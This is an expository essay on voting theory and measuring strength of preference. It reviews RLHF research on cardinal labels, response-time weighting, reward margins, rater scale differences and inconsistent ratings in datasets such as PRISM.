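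A voter who knows how the others will vote never needs to give a grade other than 0 or 10. If any ballot this voter could cast would make an option win, giving that option 10 and all the others 0 would also make it win. With only two options, every voter who has a preference does best by giving the preferred option 10 and the other 0. If they all do this, the result is a majority vote, and the grades contain no information about strength of preference.

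Other ways of counting the grades don't solve this. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard considered procedures that don't use chance and have at least three possible results. He proved that if every voter always has a ballot that is best whatever the others do, then one voter is a dictator. This holds whether the ballots contain rankings, grades or anything else.

The economist Aanund Hylland extended this to lotteries in 1980. Suppose a rule uses people's reported utilities for three or more options, nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and the rule always picks an option that is everybody's favourite if there is one. Then it must draw one voter at random, with chances fixed in advance, and pick that voter's favourite. Such a rule does not use the strength of anyone's preferences. If Ann, Ben and Cat are equally likely to be drawn, its expected total utility is 17, compared with 22 for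 y.

These theorems show that some voters will sometimes have a reason to exaggerate, but not how many will do it. The French ballots suggest that exaggeration is far from universal. A voter who wanted to maximize their effect wouldn't need the middle of three grades, yet on the 0, 1, 2 scale more than half of the voters gave it to a candidate they approved of. Baujard and colleagues asked people to treat the ballot like a real one, and they cite earlier work suggesting that strategic voting might not be a central problem for grades in political elections. But the ballots didn't count, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. People might behave differently in a real vote, especially in a small group where everyone knows what the others want. If some people did exaggerate, a long scale would increase their advantage over those who didn't.

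### Making votes expensive

One response is to make people give up more to express a stronger preference. In quadratic voting, people get a budget of credits and can cast several votes on an issue, but v votes use v² credits. The first vote uses 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more.

Suppose Ann has 100 credits to spend on two yes-or-no questions. She would gain 4 units of utility from winning the first and 3 from winning the second, and she thinks an extra vote is equally likely to decide either. If every vote cost one credit, she would spend all 100 on the first question. With quadratic prices, she does best by buying 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits. Her votes are then in the same ratio as her utilities, 4 to 3.

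This gives Ann a reason to report the relative size of her own gaps honestly, but we still can't tell how they compare with Ben's. If Ben would gain 8 from the first question and 6 from the second, he also casts 8 and 6 votes. Because their budgets are equal, the votes don't show that he cares twice as much as Ann about both questions. His votes on the first question also depend on what else is on the ballot, just as rescaled utilities depend on the list of options. If people buy votes with real money instead, they may spend more because they care more or because they are richer.

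### What the answers cannot separate

A hypothetical second Ben feels everything twice as strongly as the first. A bad job makes him twice as miserable, and looking for a new one is twice as unpleasant. He puts the sliders in the same places and gives his job the same rating, because he judges it against the best and worst jobs he can imagine, which are also twice as far apart for him. He leaves in the same year as the first Ben, because the benefit of leaving and the unpleasantness of the search have both doubled. Given the same voting budget, he casts the same votes.

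The slider experiment can therefore show that Ben's steps are roughly equal, and the data on job changes can show that his ratings reflect something he acts on. But we can't use either to distinguish the two Bens. Calibrating with vignettes doesn't help, because the second Ben would also feel twice as strongly about the lives in the vignettes and would give them the same ratings as the first.

A researcher can get a common unit for strength of preference by assuming that the difference between two described lives matters equally to everyone. For some differences, such as the one between being in severe pain and being free of it, many people would accept this as a rough approximation. It is still an assumption, and respondents' answers would be the same if it were false.

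## Experiments that add strength of preference to AI training

To learn how strongly people prefer one chatbot response to another, developers can ask them to state an amount of money, ask them to give a grade, or record how long each choice takes. Researchers have tried all three, so far mostly on a small scale.

### Trading one prompt against another

Even one person's rankings can contain too little information to train on, because training often improves a model's answers to some prompts and worsens its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 comparisons held out of a DPO training run. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits the comparisons, fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of them ended higher than it started.

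Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 to the developer, and model 2 words its answers to two other prompts slightly better, which is worth 0.2 each. Model 2 wins two of the three comparisons, but model 1 is worth 99.6 more to the developer in total.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method which uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the best available model.

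1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 is better on one of them and model 2 on the other.
2. Take two developers who agree about which response to each prompt is better but give the prompts different weights, so that one prefers model 1 and the other prefers model 2.
3. Both developers answer every comparison in the same way. Any training method therefore picks the same model for both, and for one of them it is the wrong model.

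Ann, Ben and Cat had the same problem, with people in place of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences among models satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The value of a model is then a sum over prompts, which requires unit comparability between prompts. But one developer can judge directly which improvement matters more, so Robbins's doubt about access to other minds doesn't arise. Whitfill and Slocum say that they optimise a single developer's preferences and do not aggregate preferences across people.

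They add that choice frequencies can't supply the missing information about strength of preference, because people would nearly always choose the corrected response, whether it fixed an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous health advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair.

### What people said they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, who judged over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, a labeller picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For some pairs, they instead gave the improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. Stating the strength of a preference reportedly took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing. One labeller valued a full answer to a question about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was an error message. The value was 0.13 for another pair, in which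 both answers were accurate and one was more informative.

A variant of DPO, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), then trains the model so that the gap between its implied rewards for two responses matches the stated amount as closely as possible. With unlimited accurate data, fitting rewards to such amounts and maximising those rewards leads to the best available model, provided that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the developer.

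The labellers never had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review which found that real and hypothetical payments are not very different, but it covered other goods. They also divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this by saying that multiplying all utilities by a constant changes nothing, which is true only if the constant is the same for everyone, and theirs differs from person to person. Each training example came from one labeller, so the division would shrink the amounts of somebody who happened to judge more important prompts.

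The rescaling makes sense if all five labellers are estimating one developer's preference in different units. If they were expressing their own preferences, the rescaling would be the equal-variance rule for combining different people's preferences, which needs an ethical defence. The labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small set of shared examples.

### Whether the payments improved training

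The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. Training could change only how often model 1's responses were given instead of model 2's. If each model has one fixed response to each prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, as in a majority vote, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total of stated gains.

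CDPO favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 91.7 per cent of these and DPO in 33.3 per cent, counting either choice as right if the labeller was indifferent. The amounts changed the result in about one case in eight, usually for the better. But the labellers stated their amounts before they judged the models, so they may have added them up in their heads. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which could exaggerate the gain.

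In a simulation, a reward model stood in for people. CDPO used the exact difference in reward between two responses, while DPO used only which response scored higher. The model trained with CDPO reached a 50 per cent higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. Exact differences are clearly useful, but people do not report the strength of their preferences exactly.

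Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on the labellers' real answers.

| How often the trained model favours the better response | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
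| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

CDPO gets no more pairs right overall, but it does better on the pairs people care about and worse on matters of style, as one would hope from information about strength of preference. The low overall accuracy is still a concern, because tossing a coin would get about half the pairs right.

The results also depend heavily on λ, the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The table uses λ = 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO favours the better response in 65 per cent of pairs and DPO in 50 per cent, while at 0.25 both do so in 34 per cent. CDPO never does worse than DPO in these checks, but such large swings make it hard to say how much the payments help. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, CDPO wins 5.9 per cent of contests and DPO 3.8 per cent, a difference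 of 2.1 percentage points that Whitfill and Slocum describe as almost 55 per cent more wins.

### How long people take to choose

Echenique and colleagues want to add up preferences across people, who may be anonymous and may each make only one choice. Their method relies on people choosing quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close.

They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's evidence for A over B starts at zero and moves up and down at random, with an average speed v (the drift) equal to their utility for A minus their utility for B. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. If we ignore how long the choice takes, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. The average time to choose is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1.

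The table adds response times to the earlier example of a 70 per cent majority and a 30 per cent minority. β was 5 in that example, so the threshold is 2.5.

| | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of picking A | Average time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.2 | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Minority | −1 | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Minority, if it cared ten times as much | −10 | Almost 0% | 0.25 |
| Everyone, in a population without disagreement | 0.011 | 51.4% | 6.2 |

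When the minority cares ten times as much, it answers about ten times as fast. Average response time also distinguishes the divided population (4.8) from the one in the last row (6.2).

#### From times to average utility

The method weights each answer by response time alone and counts the weight as positive for A and negative for B. With a threshold of 2.5, the weight is 2.1 for an answer given after 1 unit of time, 0.85 after 2, 0.13 after 5 and less than 0.01 after 10.

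For a person with drift v, the choice and the time are independent, so the average of choice times weight equals the average choice times the average weight. If picking A counts as 1 and picking B as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv), which levels off as the preference gets stronger. The average weight is v/tanh(bv), which corrects for this, so the product is exactly v. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other smooth function of time gives this result for every v.

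Averages can be combined, so the average of everyone's answers is the population's average utility difference, whatever the mix of preferences. In the example this average is −0.16, which correctly ranks B above A. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1, which no method can guarantee from choices alone.

The threshold b also has to come from the data. Very quick answers are rarer when people demand more evidence, so b can be estimated from the fastest answers. As s grows, −ln(average of e^(−st)) / √(2s) approaches b, where t is the response time. This converges slowly, and Echenique and colleagues combine two values of s to reduce the error.

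#### How well it has worked

In simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off as data was added, while the new method's error kept shrinking. The only test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. Echenique and colleagues fitted each participant's preferences separately, averaged them, and tried to recover the direction of this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was off by about 3.6 degrees and the Bradley–Terry estimate by about 6.5. The Bradley–Terry error was already fairly small, and the participants did not compare AI responses. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

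#### When thresholds differ

Echenique and colleagues assume everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, their estimate of b approaches the lowest threshold in the population. In the earlier example where Ann prefers A by 0.4 and Ben prefers B by 0.4, A won most of their pooled comparisons because Ben's choices were noisier. In this model, Ann's threshold is 2.5 and Ben's is 0.5.

With response times, the method comes to treat both thresholds as 0.5. An answer that takes longer than half a unit of time then has a weight below 0.01, and almost all of Ann's answers take longer than that. Her preference adds almost nothing to the total, while Ben's counts in full, so the hasty person now decides the result. The error is now in the opposite direction, and B seems better by 0.2 on average when the two options are equally good.

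If thresholds lie in a narrow range, the estimated threshold is still roughly right. Developers can also estimate separate thresholds for groups they can identify, such as people doing different tasks.

Reading time is another difficulty, because two long responses take a while to compare even when the preference between them is strong. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but they leave delays that vary at random or from person to person for future work. Careless clicking would do more damage, because very fast answers get so much weight. With a threshold of 2.5, an answer after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 24.6, nearly thirty times that of an answer after 2 units.

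The model also fixes a common unit by assumption, since a utility difference of 1 means that evidence builds up at a certain speed relative to random noise. Response times, like survey ratings, therefore can't show whether one person feels everything twice as strongly as another.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) use response times to learn more from each comparison. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies response times to people the model hasn't seen before, and also uses one fixed threshold for everyone.

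### Grades such as "slightly better"

Labellers can also grade how much better a response is, without naming an amount. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, developers most often throw this information away and keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward model minimised

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where σ is the logistic function and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. A larger margin pushes the two rewards further apart. Meta removed it for Llama 3 because the gains diminished at larger scale. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a margin makes reward models more accurate, especially when two responses are easy to tell apart.

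*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss by the grade instead, so a comparison with a grade of 3 counts as three comparisons. A reward model trained this way scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, and beat models trained with the plain loss or the margin. The score rose to 93.7 when training started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same loss. So grades have helped, but RewardBench tests only the order of responses, not whether the distances between them are right.

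The choice of loss matters more when people disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of people say A is slightly better (a grade of 1) and 30 per cent say B is much better (a grade of 3).

| Loss | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 |
| With the grade as a margin | 1.31 |
| Multiplied by the grade | −0.25 |

The margin increases A's lead. A single comparison has limited influence on the rewards, however large its margin, so here the 30 per cent can never outweigh the 70 per cent. If the loss is instead multiplied by a weight for strength of preference, B wins when "much better" has more than 7/3 times the weight of "slightly better".

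The result then depends on which numbers developers give to the grades. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses equal steps between grades by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset, INF-ORM, in which an AI judge's grades count as 1 for "slightly better", 3 for "better" and 10 for "much better". With only two grades, A wins the example if they count as 1 and 2, but B wins easily if they count as 1 and 10.

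*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls the existing approaches heuristic and treats the grades as ordered categories. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids grades by asking which of two preferences is stronger, even if they concern different prompts. These comparisons are closer to what Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires, though they give only the order of the gaps, not their sizes.

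### How differently people use a scale

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked the same 15 experts for both ratings and comparisons. The experts judged Chinese paintings, not AI responses, in three groups of five, with 50 paintings per group. They could look at reference paintings for the scores throughout the rating task. Even so, each expert's average score ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of an expert's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Some of this variation may be because the groups saw different paintings.

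The experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they rated them. On an index from 0 to 1, agreement among their rankings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. But the comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. The comparisons also didn't determine how far apart the paintings' scores should be. When Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn the same comparisons into scores, the results differed by 0.28 points on average, or by 0.16 when they fixed the scale with ratings on which the experts agreed closely.

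In the workshop paper *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tries to correct for such differences in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj assumes that each person's score equals a shared reward times that person's slope, plus that person's offset. The slope and offset are the b and a of a private cardinal scale. Most people give too few ratings to estimate them reliably, so the method pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings.

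Across 1,394 people, the error in predicting new scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6 per cent, though predictions got worse for 28.1 per cent of people. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by about 7.5 per cent. Offsets don't affect how a sum of utilities ranks the options, so most of the improvement came from correcting differences that a utilitarian can ignore. The full correction left the order of each person's predicted scores essentially unchanged, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 per cent. In a separate test on four other language models, it greatly increased the error for two of them.

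The slopes matter when adding up scores across people, but a developer who uses them to put everyone's scores on one scale assumes that people with steep slopes use the scale differently rather than care more.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form one only when asked. If this happens in AI training data, some of the answers have no strength of preference behind them to measure.

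They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the same was true of 240 of 673 pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

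Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. Based on their own reading of the content, they attribute 25 to people who had no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They expect preferences to be stable when one response is plainly better than the other.

The errors may not cancel out. More consistent raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 is consistent and has a high average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

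One reply is that inconsistency is informative. Someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a Bradley–Terry fit uses this kind of variation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the point for preferences that people form on the spot, but not when people have no preference or when their answers follow the wording of a question.

Numerical answers make the problem worse. When people only choose, an answer from someone with no opinion counts as one vote. On a scale from 0 to 100, the person who rated the greeting produced a gap of 90 points, which can outweigh four real differences of 20 points each. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions. Developers could then check whether a rater who reports a large gap reports it again.
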